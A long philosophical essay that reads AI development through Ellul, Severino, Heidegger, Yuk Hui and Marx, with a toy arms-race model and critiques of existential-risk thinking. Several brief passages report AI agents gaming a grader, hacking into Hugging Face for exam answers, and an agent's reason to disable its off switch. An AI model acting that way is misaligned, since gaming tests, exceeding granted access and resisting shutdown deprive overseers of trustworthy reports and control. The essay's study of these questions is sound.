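In *The Technological Society* (1954), Jacques Ellul, a French law professor and Protestant lay theologian, wrote about technique, his word for all the methods that people choose for their efficiency. Examples include a steam engine, a filing system, an advertising campaign and an athlete's training plan. People usually had a sensible reason for choosing each method, but Ellul thought these choices had added up to a system that nobody directs and that people now serve. The danger he describes does not require a machine to have a self or a goal.

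### Five features of modern technique

Ellul begins with automatic choice. Once people can measure which of two methods works better, they use that one, and anyone who prefers the slower method has to justify it. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words of a text at once during training instead of in order, as the usual designs did. It trained faster and scored better, and within a few years almost every developer of language models had adopted it, without anyone having to decide whether the world needed language models that could grow so large.

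Self-augmentation means that technique grows through many small improvements by people who are not thinking about the whole. Video gamers paid for faster graphics chips just to get better pictures, but the chips happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Neural networks then created demand for still faster chips, and engineers now use AI to help design them.

Ellul uses "unity" to mean that techniques form one whole, so people cannot keep the good uses and discard the bad ones. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had software that searched for new drugs and gave lower scores to molecules likely to be toxic. In an experiment published in 2022, its researchers changed the software to favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The case partly supports Ellul, since the same knowledge serves both purposes,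 but making VX also takes ingredients and a laboratory, which governments can control.

Technique is also universal, in that it spreads to every country and every part of life. In *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* (December 2025), from Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group that has long campaigned against new technologies, Cédric Mulet-Marquis gives an example from his own teaching at a French lycée. He writes that no pupils used AI for their homework four or five years ago. So many now do that he sees little point in setting or marking it.

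The last feature is autonomy, which means that politics, economics and morality adapt to technique and no longer direct it. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in July he announced a new company, xAI, to build them. Ellul would expect much the same from anyone in Musk's position, whatever their character, because a person who holds back on principle leaves the work to others.

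*Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes a later text in which Ellul wrote that technique consists only of means, but that these means obey their own laws and no longer serve ends. He concluded that the ethical problem lies in the whole system and that judging one technical object at a time misses it. AI companies mostly judge one object at a time, by testing each model before release.

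Ellul's account depends mainly on automatic choice, which has a gap because a method is efficient only for some purpose. The chatbot that keeps people talking longest is the best one for a company that sells advertising and may be the worst for a lonely user, so somebody has to decide what to measure before anyone can use measurements to choose between chatbots. Ellul's system therefore seems to need an end after all, and the Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino (1929–2020) offered one.

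### How the tool becomes the purpose

In *Il destino della tecnica* ("The destiny of technique", 1998), Severino argues that the great forces of the Western tradition, among them Christianity, the Enlightenment, capitalism, democracy and communism, have each used technology to make their own ends prevail over the others'. He made the argument most plainly in a lecture at the Italian embassy in Moscow in December 1998, which was published in English as *Technics, Nihilism, Truth* (2011).

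Severino starts from the common view that technology is a neutral tool, good or bad according to its use. The forces that use it have ends that exclude one another, since a fully capitalist world could not also be a fully Christian one. To prevail, or merely to survive, each has to preserve and increase the power of its tools, so its values have to give way whenever they conflict with that power. After enough of these conflicts, the growth of the tools has become the real aim. People then make profits and promote democracy because these help technology to grow, and only for as long as they do.

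Severino's account also fills the gap in Ellul's. Severino says technique has an end of its own, the unlimited growth of the capacity to achieve ends. A method can be efficient in that sense even if nobody has decided what it is for.

Severino gave his Moscow audience the example of the Soviet Union. He argued that Marxist doctrine had hampered Soviet technology far more than capitalism ever hampered its own, so the state had to give up Marxism to save its technical power, above all its nuclear arsenal. This is not very convincing. Soviet leaders lost control of reforms that they had meant to rescue socialism, and in the 1990s Russian governments let much of the country's science go unfunded, which they would have been unlikely to do if technical power were their highest goal.

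A decision Google made in February 2025 fits better. The company dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. On Severino's reading, Google gave up a value to strengthen the means of defending values. The executives could answer that they had changed their minds about what defending democracy requires. One decision is not enough to tell which description is right, but a long run of similar decisions would support Severino's.

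In *Capitalismo senza futuro* ("Capitalism without a future"), Severino (2012) explains that the "sunset" of capitalism means that profit stops being the purpose of society and becomes a means to technical power. Private profit does not have to end. This makes his forecast hard to check, because companies would go on earning money and parliaments would go on voting. One would have to see whether profit or technical power gives way when the two conflict.

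Severino thinks this kind of reversal is much older than modern technology. In *La potenza dell'errare* (2013) he recalls Aristotle's contrast between using money to buy goods and using goods to get more money. In each reversal, the original means becomes the end, and the original end becomes a means to it.

Umberto Galimberti, a philosopher and psychoanalyst who studied under Severino, gives a related account in *Psiche e techne* (1999). He borrows Hegel's idea that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. When technical means were few, people could choose an end and then look for the means. Now almost any end requires technical means, so people have to secure those first and form their ends from what the means make possible. Galimberti therefore calls technique an environment instead of a tool. He disagrees with Severino about its purpose, arguing that technique has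 none and simply functions.

### Two developers in a race

A small model shows how far rivalry alone can carry the argument. Suppose two AI developers each have 100 units of effort to divide between capability and the purpose they were founded for, which might be curing disease or making AI safe. Only the winner gets to pursue its purpose, and it achieves as much as it has effort left over. A developer that spends *k* on capability against a rival's *K* wins with probability

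*p* = *k*ʳ / (*k*ʳ + *K*ʳ),

where *r* measures how much a lead matters. If *r* is 1, spending twice as much as the rival gives odds of 2 to 1. If *r* is 8, it gives odds of 256 to 1.

Each developer chooses *k* to make *p*(100 − *k*) as large as possible, which requires

*r*(1 − *p*)/*k* = 1/(100 − *k*).

The two developers are alike, so in equilibrium each wins half the time. Putting *p* = ½ into the equation gives

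*k* = 100*r*/(*r* + 2).

When a lead matters little (*r* = 1), each developer spends 33 units on capability and keeps 67 for its purpose. As a lead matters more, each keeps less, with 50 units left at *r* = 2, 20 at *r* = 8 and 10 at *r* = 18. The extra spending doesn't change either developer's chance of winning. If both held capability at 10, each would still win half the time and would have 90 units left for its purpose. The same arithmetic would apply to two states that want to spread rival political systems.

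In the model, the purpose shrinks but never vanishes, and capability remains a means to it. Severino argues for the stronger conclusion that the means becomes the end, and selection among developers can partly support this. At *r* = 8, a developer that insists on keeping half its effort for its purpose loses to one that keeps a fifth, at odds of about 43 to 1. After several such contests, most of the surviving developers will be those that cared least about anything except capability, even if none of them has changed its mind.

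But the race could also end. Severino expects rivalry between states to produce a planetary "Superstate", a technical apparatus that subordinates every government. He saw the joint dominance of the United States and the Soviet Union as an early sign of it. (Zhao's *Tianxia* is also a world order, but one meant to restrain technology.) An apparatus without rivals would no longer need to grow to survive, so its continued growth would need another explanation.

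Severino argues that belief in an eternal truth, such as a divine law, once limited what people could do with their tools. Philosophers of the last two centuries have argued that no such truth exists, so in his view nobody can now declare an absolute limit on technical action. Even if this is right, it doesn't give people a reason to continue. People also observe limits they don't consider absolute, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road.

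Severino regards the whole development as part of a much deeper error, the belief that things change at all. When people say that wood becomes ash, he argues, they imply that the wood finally *is* ash, and so that a thing is something other than itself, which is impossible. Most philosophers would reply that the same matter can be wood at one time and ash at a later time without contradiction. A reader can reject this argument and still accept his argument about rivals and their tools.

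### An agent's means and a civilisation's means

In the model, the developer's purpose makes no difference to the race, because the formula for *k* contains only *r*. Similarly, in Bostrom's off-switch example, it makes no difference whether the agent counts sand or calculates pi. Instrumental convergence and Severino's reversal both start from the fact that power is useful for almost anything.

Bostrom and Severino differ on what happens to the goal. Bostrom's agent gathers resources to serve its final goal and has reason to protect that goal from change. If it noticed that gathering resources had become an end in itself, it would treat this as a malfunction and try to correct it. Severino thinks that means turning into ends is the normal course of history. Human institutions have no fixed final goal. Their staff change, their founders die, and the people who join a powerful organisation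 may like it for its power.

The pressure Severino describes also comes mainly from rivalry. A civilisation without internal rivals would be free of that main source, whereas an agent alone in the world would still have reason to disable its off switch. A world government could in principle end the race between developers and still build a machine that escapes its control. Conversely, if researchers solved alignment completely, so that every AI system did exactly what its owner intended, Severino's process would continue and might well speed up, because each rival would have a better tool and even less reason to hold back.

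The two arguments therefore need different evidence. Researchers can test instrumental convergence by checking whether AI agents seek access or resist shutdown, but testing Severino's argument would mean studying the people around the machine, for example by counting how often developers weaken a safety commitment after a competitor moves ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote such a case into its own rules, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change, so some commitment to safety remains, but the rule still makes OpenAI's caution depend on its least careful competitor.

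Some French critics would say that Bostrom's argument is a product of technique. Bonanni (2025), in *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* ("Are human beings machines like any others?"), attacks the definition of intelligence as the ability to reach goals in a wide range of environments. He finds four historical meanings of the word: a store of knowledge, the ability to make sense of things, effective action, and a way of living in relation to one's surroundings. The definition includes effective action and the data processing it requires, but omits understanding and relation. Bonanni traces this reduction to Thomas Hobbes, who described reason as calculation, and to economists, who pictured people as calculating their own interest.

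If he is right, the orthogonality thesis sounds plausible partly because modern people already think of reason as a skill that can serve any end. That would not make the thesis false, because Bostrom's argument depends only on this narrow kind of intelligence. Bonanni also writes that computers can answer "how" but never "why". This is harder to defend now that they prove theorems, since a proof shows why a result must hold.

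### Technologies that people did stop

Ellul can be accused of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and society has to follow. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) summarizes his view as holding that people may be able to govern individual technologies, but that the technical complex as a whole has escaped their control and now develops independently. Methods have no aims of their own, however, and when Ellul writes that technique advances by itself, he hides the people who advance it.

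Ellul's own history of technique is a story about money, government and persuasion, and it could have gone differently. He describes societies that kept technique within bounds. Medieval guilds made rules about tools, Roman lawyers worked with as few legal forms as they could, and craftsmen generally tried to become more skilful with the tools they had before looking for new ones. This changed partly because businessmen and states had an interest in technique. James Watt had a working steam engine but was ruined until Matthew Boulton, a businessman, saw the profit in it. States wanted technical power over their enemies. Workers resisted, and as late as 1848 some were demanding the suppression of machinery. In Ellul's account they accepted machines because Marx persuaded them that the fault lay with their masters, and because shorter hours, medicine and better housing then seemed to prove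 him right.

There are modern cases too. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

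A defender of Ellul can explain away some of these bans. Chemical companies had substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases, so one technique replaced another. Italy went on to import electricity from France, which makes most of its power in nuclear plants. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme. But if defenders attribute every successful ban to a better alternative, and take every failed ban as proof that nobody can stop technique, then no event could count against the theory.

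In the successful refusals, those who refused did not expect to be beaten by those who carried on. Italy's decision made its energy more expensive, but no rival used nuclear power stations to conquer it. A country without human clones loses nothing to a country that has some. The United States could give up germ warfare because it had nuclear weapons. So automatic choice is not a general law, but Severino's narrower claim about rivals holds up quite well. That is also the claim that matters for AI, since companies and governments do expect to lose to whoever carries on.

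In a foreword for American readers, Ellul wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people became fully aware of the threat and decided to assert their freedom. He also made exceptions for a general war and an act of God. Matlack considers it unjust to call Ellul a doomsayer, given his religious commitments and his other books. Severino makes no such exceptions. He says that he gives no advice and only shows what peoples are destined to want, so the successful bans are a bigger problem for him than for Ellul.

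### French critics of AI and the extinction warnings

Éric Sadin modelled the title of his 2018 book, *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, on Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Technique, or what is at stake this century"). He argues that computers used to store and process information, while AI now tells people what is true and then what to do about it. The instruction may be as mild as a suggested route or as strict as a warehouse system's orders to its workers. In February 2025, while governments and companies held an AI summit in Paris, Sadin helped organise a counter-summit. In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The desert of ourselves"), published later that year, he turned to systems that write and create in people's place.

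Besnier, Besse and Duquesne find Severino's reversal in the AI industry, though they don't mention him. In *Intelligence artificielle*, an article for the newspaper La Croix in May 2024, they write that the race for ever bigger models has no objective, and therefore no limit except the supply of data and what the planet can bear. It is hard to name a model size at which any developer has promised to stop, though developers would object that they do have objectives, such as curing diseases.

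Mulet-Marquis disagrees with Ellul about the autonomy of technique. He insists that AI is a choice and that no law of nature or direction of history makes it inevitable, since such a law would make political struggle pointless. He thinks "progress" now plays the role that God's order once did, in that only a heretic would question it and it conveniently protects the people in charge. He names those who gain, starting with the manufacturers, and compares them to the tobacco industry.

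Yet his best example shows how people can lose a choice that no law has taken away. He imagines insurers refusing to cover decisions that a person makes without consulting a machine. Each insurer might have sound statistics to support its refusal. Anyone could still decide alone, but few could afford the uninsured risk, and after a while hardly anyone would take it. This would be an instance of Ellul's automatic choice, and it wouldn't require anyone to intend harm.

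These writers are impatient with warnings of human extinction. Besnier and colleagues say that predicting when machines will overtake people distracts from less visible dangers, above all the danger that people who deal with machines all day become like them. Mulet-Marquis goes further, calling the warnings an old trick for manipulating people through fear. He writes that some people shout about Armageddon so that everything short of it will look harmless or even desirable. He doesn't expect computers to seize power, because he thinks people will gladly give up their independence.

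Mulet-Marquis offers no evidence that anyone planned this effect. The charge has some force against company heads who warn of extinction while continuing to build AI, but none against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the building to stop. He himself fears that AI will replace heads of state in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and that an accident in a virus laboratory will cause a planetary disaster. Since he accepts that technology could kill on that scale, he needs more than an accusation of bad faith to dismiss the other warnings.

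His view of a moratorium has a similar difficulty. He calls it a diversion because a delay of one, five or ten years would not solve any of the problems that AI creates, but elsewhere in the same text he says it would be good to halt some kinds of research, at least for a time, and think about whether they are useful. To those who say France must keep up with the United States, China and Russia, he replies that it makes no sense to rush towards an abyss because others are going there. That is a good reason for all of them to stop together, but a weaker one for a country to stop alone if the others can drag it in with them. A moratorium is one of the few ways they might begin to stop together.

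## The world as stock to be ordered: Heidegger and Yuk Hui

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) argued that the main threat comes not from machines but from a way of seeing in which everything looks like stock waiting for use. This way of seeing could persist even after a complete halt to AI research. Ellul wrote about the methods people choose, while Heidegger asked how the world must already look to people for those methods to seem obvious.

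### How a river becomes a power supply

Heidegger starts from the ordinary definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. He accepts that this is correct, even for modern technology such as a jet aircraft, but thinks it leaves out what matters. To find what is missing, he considers a silversmith in ancient Greece making a chalice for a sacrifice. Philosophers traditionally name four causes of the chalice: the silver, the shape, the rite it is for, and the smith. Modern people think of only the smith's work as a cause. Heidegger believes the Greeks saw all four as jointly responsible for the chalice appearing in the world. On this view, making is a kind of revealing, his term for how something comes to show up as what it is.

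For Heidegger, modern technology also reveals things, but by making demands on them. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company sees a tract of land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal until someone wants heat. The old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined two banks and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that the holiday industry has put the landscape on call too.

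Heidegger calls things seen in this way standing-reserve, meaning stock ready for further use, and he calls the way of seeing enframing (*Gestell* in German). Enframing can happen without anything as large as a power station. Suppose a couple keep a spare bedroom for visiting relatives, then look up what it would earn on a letting site. From then on an empty week looks like lost income, and so does a cousin's visit, even if they never let the room.

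Heidegger argues that people come to count as stock too, and cites ordinary talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients as evidence. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now serves an industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers, which produce public opinion on demand. He adds that people never become *mere* stock, because they also do the ordering. But people who see everything as stock have little reason to exempt themselves, even while they feel like lords of the earth.

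For Heidegger the greatest danger is that enframing drives out every other way of seeing and hides the fact that it is only one of several. This could happen while everyone is alive, healthy and well supplied, and people would have trouble noticing the loss because they would need one of the lost ways of seeing to notice it. He thinks nobody can simply decide to stop seeing the world this way, since nobody decided to start, but he denies that it is an unalterable fate. He hopes that art and patient questioning might let things show up differently, but admits that no one can tell whether they will.

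### Workers as training data

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that she had to wear a camera that recorded every movement of her hands, so that developers could train robots to do the job. It was the third time she had worn one, and she learned its purpose only from NPR. Developers need millions of hours of such footage. Her skill has become a deposit for them to extract, like the coal in Heidegger's example. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly called data "the fossil fuel of AI", as reported in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*.

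Astha Kapoor, who studies the effects of technology at the Aapti Institute, describes what happened in Karur more simply, as exploitation. A case where workers know about the recording and earn good money would help show whether Heidegger adds anything, and Meta comes close. In April 2026 the company began to install software that records its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and sometimes their screens, to train AI agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which the company expects agents to "primarily do the work". Exploitation explains less here. Staff at a company that has long treated its users' behaviour as raw material have become raw material themselves, as Heidegger expected. But the rush to build better agents would also explain this, without any theory of how people see the world.

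Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, looks for enframing inside the models. To work out how much each word in a text matters to another, a language model gives every word a score *s* and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*share of word i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*).

The softmax formula turns a language model's scores for three possible next words, say 2, 1 and 0, into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. One word's probability can rise only if others fall, and every word is placed on a single scale. Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, compares this to a public world in which only comparable things count. Shakeri says this is an interpretation, and it is a fair warning about what models may leave out. But a teacher who averages a pupil's marks also puts everything on one scale, so the formula is weak evidence about how a whole age sees the world.

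### Whether anything could count against enframing

Shakeri also holds that technical advances, such as fairer models or models that estimate their own uncertainty, only improve calculation and so stay within enframing. This makes the idea hard to test, as does Heidegger's answer about the Rhine. After a chemical fire near Basel poisoned the river in 1986, the countries along it set out to bring back the salmon, which had vanished decades earlier, and salmon swim there again. The recovery seems to show that people can still see a river as more than a power supply, but a follower of Heidegger can reply that officials set targets and counted the fish, and so managed the river as stock of another kind. If damming a river and restoring it both fit the theory, neither is evidence for it.

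Part of Heidegger's argument is a description, not a prediction, and readers can judge it by whether it helps them notice what they had missed, as the phrase "human resources" may when they stop to think about it. But the claim that enframing drives out all other ways of seeing is about history and could be false. Heidegger is a counterexample of sorts, since he lived among power stations and could still see the Rhine as the poet Friedrich Hölderlin did.

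Researchers could test a weaker version of the claim by asking nurses to describe their patients before and after a hospital starts scheduling care by algorithm, then checking whether words about flow and capacity replace other words.

### Humanity's future as a quantity

Some readers of Heidegger find enframing in the study of existential risk itself, and one of Bostrom's calculations shows why. In his 2013 paper, he supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸). The future appears here as an enormous stock that the present generation manages.

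Hecker's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), develops the charge at length. Existential-risk researchers want far more care with new technologies, but according to Hecker they never ask what technology is. They take it to be a neutral tool, as their talk of "dual-use" technologies shows. This view is biased toward technology, because people who credit tools with good results and blame users for bad ones will usually want more tools.

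On this view, natural disasters are failures of technique. Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who writes about people who died of cold on top of the materials for a fire and says the deeper cause was lack of knowledge. Hecker applies Heidegger's phrase "technological behaviour" to the whole field, which responds to the fear of losing control over technology by planning for more complete control.

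*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter in Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes how the field of existential risk uses the word "existential". Schuster and Woods say they have found nobody in the field who discusses what the word means. Existentialist philosophers hold that people care about their lives and about one another partly because they can lose both, while Bostrom, who hopes for a posthuman future, treats mortality as another problem to solve. Schuster and Woods would start with people already at risk from colonialism, racism or poverty, and they doubt that reducing risk to humanity in the abstract makes sense.

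Cerrato and Baker (2023), in *Between Futurology and Extinction*, apply Heidegger's thought to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heidegger said in 1967 that futurologists study only an "extended present", because they stay within possibilities that people have already calculated. Cerrato and Baker point out that the statement leaves out climate change. They also object to picturing AI as a single outside force when the threats are scattered across many uses and places.

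A follower of Heidegger might go further and say that the machine in the misalignment argument reflects how its inventors see the world. Yudkowsky once wrote that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since it could use their atoms for something else. Such a machine would treat everything as stock to be ordered, which is how Heidegger said modern people see the world. That may help explain why the idea occurred to engineers, but it doesn't change the result of the off-switch calculation.

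An existential-risk researcher can also reply that counting is compatible with caring. A doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure has not reduced the patient to a number. Hecker points out that extinction would end any chance of recovering other ways of seeing. Heidegger showed little interest in this. He wrote that an uncanny change would come over the world precisely if the hydrogen bombs did *not* explode. Hecker finds the researchers' motive quite ordinary, since they want humanity to survive. Bostrom's definition could even cover Heidegger's fear, because a rich world whose people could never again see anything except stock might count as a flawed realisation of humanity's potential.

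The charge does apply to Bostrom's arithmetic. He gets his figure of a hundred million lives by multiplying a guess by a fraction that nobody could measure, and the deaths of a million living people look minor next to it. But researchers can drop that calculation and still worry about AI, because a danger to everyone now alive is reason enough.

Hecker is just as critical of Heidegger, who believed that no conference of statesmen or scientists could steer the atomic age. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and after the war he described the extermination camps as essentially the same as mechanised agriculture. Critics, including his former student Günther Anders, think that treating such crimes as destiny absolves everyone and removes any reason to act.

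### Cosmotechnics

Heidegger describes a single history of technology, which begins in Greece and ends with the whole planet enframed. Yuk Hui, who studied computer engineering in Hong Kong and now teaches philosophy in Rotterdam, thinks there have been other histories and could be more. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he introduced the word "cosmotechnics" for the way technical activity joins a culture's moral order to its idea of the cosmos.

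One of his examples is the cook in the *Zhuangzi* who has cut up oxen with the same knife for nineteen years. Ordinary cooks hack at the bones and need a new knife every month. This cook guides his blade through the gaps between the joints, and he says he cares about the Way, or *dao*, which goes beyond skill. The lord watching him says the cook has taught him how to live. A manual of efficient butchery might recommend the same cuts but would leave out this connection between handling a knife well and living well.

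Hui thinks China lost that connection after its defeats in the Opium Wars. Reformers tried to import Western machines as mere instruments while keeping Chinese thought intact, but they failed because the machines changed how people lived and thought. Hui argues for technodiversity, meaning many technologies that grow out of different ideas of a good life, rather than a return to the past. For example, he and the computer scientist Harry Halpin proposed a social network that people would join through group projects instead of individual profiles.

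It is less clear what technodiversity would mean for advanced AI. Chinese laboratories train transformers just as American ones do, as we would expect from Severino's argument about rivals. The cook can keep his method only as long as he doesn't have to compete with a faster slaughterhouse, and the same is true of a laboratory. It is also unclear whether diversity would make AI safer. It might prevent one flaw from affecting every system, but each kind of system would need its own safety tests.

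### Clockwork and feedback

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) argues that people misjudge AI because they imagine something like a mechanical watch, in which each part pushes the next and one broken gear stops everything. Hui finds this picture in John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. A modern AI system is instead recursive, meaning that the results of what it does change what it does next.

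A toy version of machine learning shows the difference. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². At each step the training program moves *w* against the slope of the error, by a quarter of that slope:

new *w* = *w* − ¼ × 2(*w* − 3).

Starting from 0, *w* goes to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, halving its distance from 3 each time. If somebody changes it to 10, it returns toward 3 through 6.5, 4.75 and 3.875, whereas a watch can't recover from losing a gear.

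Hui is right that the clockwork picture is out of date, but correcting it is no reason to worry less, because a machine that recovers from interference is harder to stop than a watch. The loop also corrects errors by a standard it does not set, here the 3, and the misalignment argument is about what that standard turns out to be in a system with billions of adjustable numbers.

Hui traces much of the panic to wounded pride. Following the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, he writes that machines now organise information and have displaced people from the centre of production, but people still believe they are in command. He also blames the habit of treating machines as imitation humans. That may explain why many users are frightened, but it doesn't fit Bostrom's example of an AI that calculates pi, which doesn't resemble a human.

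### Is the fear of AI a religious story?

Hui traces the fear further back, to the Bible. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history, such as Hegel's, were a secular form of Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. In these philosophies, history still moves towards a final goal, but God no longer guides it there. Hui finds the same pattern in talk about AI, where optimists and pessimists alike expect an apocalyptic end.

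Hui also recalls Hans Blumenberg's reply to Löwith in the 1960s, that people who see modern ideas as theology in disguise will miss what is new in them. He adapts this to AI, and thinks the story about the end of the world keeps people from seeing what is new about the machines.

Hui claims only that the story misleads. Like Moynihan's comparison with medieval theology, this does not settle whether the danger is real. Hui writes that climate collapse and robot revolt both evoke the end times, yet he calls fighting climate change the top priority. He evidently judges the climate warning by its evidence, and warnings about AI deserve the same treatment.

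The origin of a fear can still affect how much weight other people should give it. By Bayes's rule, learning that many people are afraid multiplies the odds that a danger is real by

P(fear | real danger) / P(fear | no danger).

Suppose a culture raised on the Book of Revelation would fear AI with probability 0.8 whether or not AI was dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the fear is not evidence either way. If the culture would fear a safe AI with probability 0.4 instead, its fear would double the odds that AI is dangerous. This calculation doesn't affect other evidence, such as the experiment in which OpenAI's o3 broke its promises when it expected a grader to reward that.

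The resemblance is also loose. In Christian eschatology the end fulfils a purpose and sets the world right, whereas in the misalignment argument it serves no purpose and people can avoid it by not building the machine. The fear also doesn't depend on the Bible. Jiang Xiaoyuan drew on a Chinese proverb when he compared AI developers to people who raise a tiger. The religious pattern better fits the hope that AI will soon abolish death.

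### The singularity after 2023

In the same essay Hui called the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as near. The term usually means a point at which technology improves itself so quickly that nobody can foresee what comes next. Hui, who was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023, thought that machines had only a formal kind of reflection and could approach a singularity only by learning to deal with content.

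The proofs of late 2026 do not refute Hui by themselves, because mathematics is the most formal of subjects. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face are a better test. They were looking for the answers to an examination, and to look there they had to work out what the examination was about and who might have the answers. In any practical sense that is dealing with content, so present systems meet much of Hui's condition. The singularity may never happen, but it is now a serious forecast rather than a "myth".

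Hui's own theory makes a singularity easier to imagine. He wrote that a clockwork machine could not speed up its reasoning exponentially without radically new hardware, and he contrasted it with today's recursive machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion", which is recursion applied to AI research. Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on practical limits such as chips, electricity and the time experiments take.

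### Three proposals instead of a pause

Hui's essay appeared three months after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. It ends with three proposals:

1. Instead of suspending AI development, people should suspend the habit of picturing machines as humans. They should treat machines as prostheses, which extend what their users can do and do not compete with them.
2. People should learn how the machines really work and fit them to different ways of life, so as to preserve the diversity of species, of thought and of technology.
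3. People should stop telling history as a march towards an apocalypse, and experiment with ethical ways of living with machines.

The idea of prosthesis is attractive and describes many uses of AI well, but a machine is a prosthesis only if it does what its user wants. Unlike an artificial leg, an AI system can go looking for test answers against its user's wishes. The first proposal therefore assumes that alignment has been solved. Experiments in living with machines also need time, which the pause was supposed to provide.

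Hui is more persuasive about the industry's prophecies. He argues that companies keep announcing the end of one job or another, and that these announcements help to bring it about. He compares modern people to an alcoholic who reasons that one more beer can't hurt, and who may stop only after hitting bottom. This comparison is itself rather apocalyptic, although Hui wants to give up stories about the end.

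### Sovereignty and the Kant test

In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), Hui turns to the states that stand in the way of technodiversity. *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on his recent books in the magazine 421, explains his use of "megamachine", a term he takes from the historian Lewis Mumford. In his usage, a megamachine is a technical and social complex so large that no ruler controls it. Rulers also cannot do without it, so they keep intervening with emergency measures until the emergency becomes normal.

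Hui wants people to think about such problems on a planetary rather than a national scale. *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, a review on the website of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*, finds that problems of sovereignty persist in his approach. One is that somebody would have to protect weaker technologies from rivals with stronger ones, and at present only states can do that. Zhao's *Tianxia* has much the same problem.

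In his newest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), Hui asks what machines can know and whether they can be moral. He separates Cartesian machines, which follow rules that programmers wrote, from Humean ones, which learn probabilities from data. Kant thought that knowledge needs both experience and forms that the mind supplies, and Hui uses this to argue that data alone will not produce intelligence. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, a summary of an interview from July 2026, mentions his favourite illustration, a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who forgets nothing and therefore cannot generalise. The story is a good argument that memory alone does not amount to intelligence, but models that prove new theorems have clearly learned to generalise.

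*Book Review: Yuk Hui, Kant Machine* (Roome, 2026) describes the "Kant test" that Hui would substitute for Turing's. A machine passes if it can give itself a moral law through its own reason; imitating someone who does is not enough. Hui thinks machines cannot pass, because they always follow rules that someone else imposed. In the interview he therefore calls alignment the wrong question, and adds that norms differ between cultures and even within one country.

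Zhao fears a machine that makes its own laws, which Hui rules out by definition. That definition does little for safety, since Bostrom's pi calculator is dangerous without any moral law of its own. If machines can never judge their own goals, the goals training gives them matter even more.

Roome admires the book but objects that its moral reasoning takes place inside a single mind, whereas people learn to judge slowly and together. Roome worries more about an overworked person handing difficult moral decisions to a fluent machine than about a machine becoming conscious. A chaplain or teacher who did this could appear to follow every ethical rule without having tested a conviction. Hui may be right that judgement cannot pass to a machine, but people can still stop exercising it.

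## Capital as a process nobody steers

Heidegger thought that a mining company digs up land because modern people have come to see land as a coal deposit. Karl Marx would have pointed out that someone can sell the coal for more than it costs to dig. In Marx's account, the urge to treat everything as a resource comes from the way money circulates, and it constrains the mine's owners as well as the miners. Marxists now apply this account to AI. In 2025, a group of alignment researchers reached a similar view from quite different assumptions.

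### Money that has to become more money

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, first published in 1867, compares two ways of trading. A peasant sells corn and spends the money on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, from commodity to money to commodity, and it is over once the peasant has the clothes. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where

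M′ = M + ΔM.

Marx calls the increment ΔM, here £10, surplus value. Without it, the merchant would have no reason to buy and sell the cotton, because he would end with the same £100 he started with.

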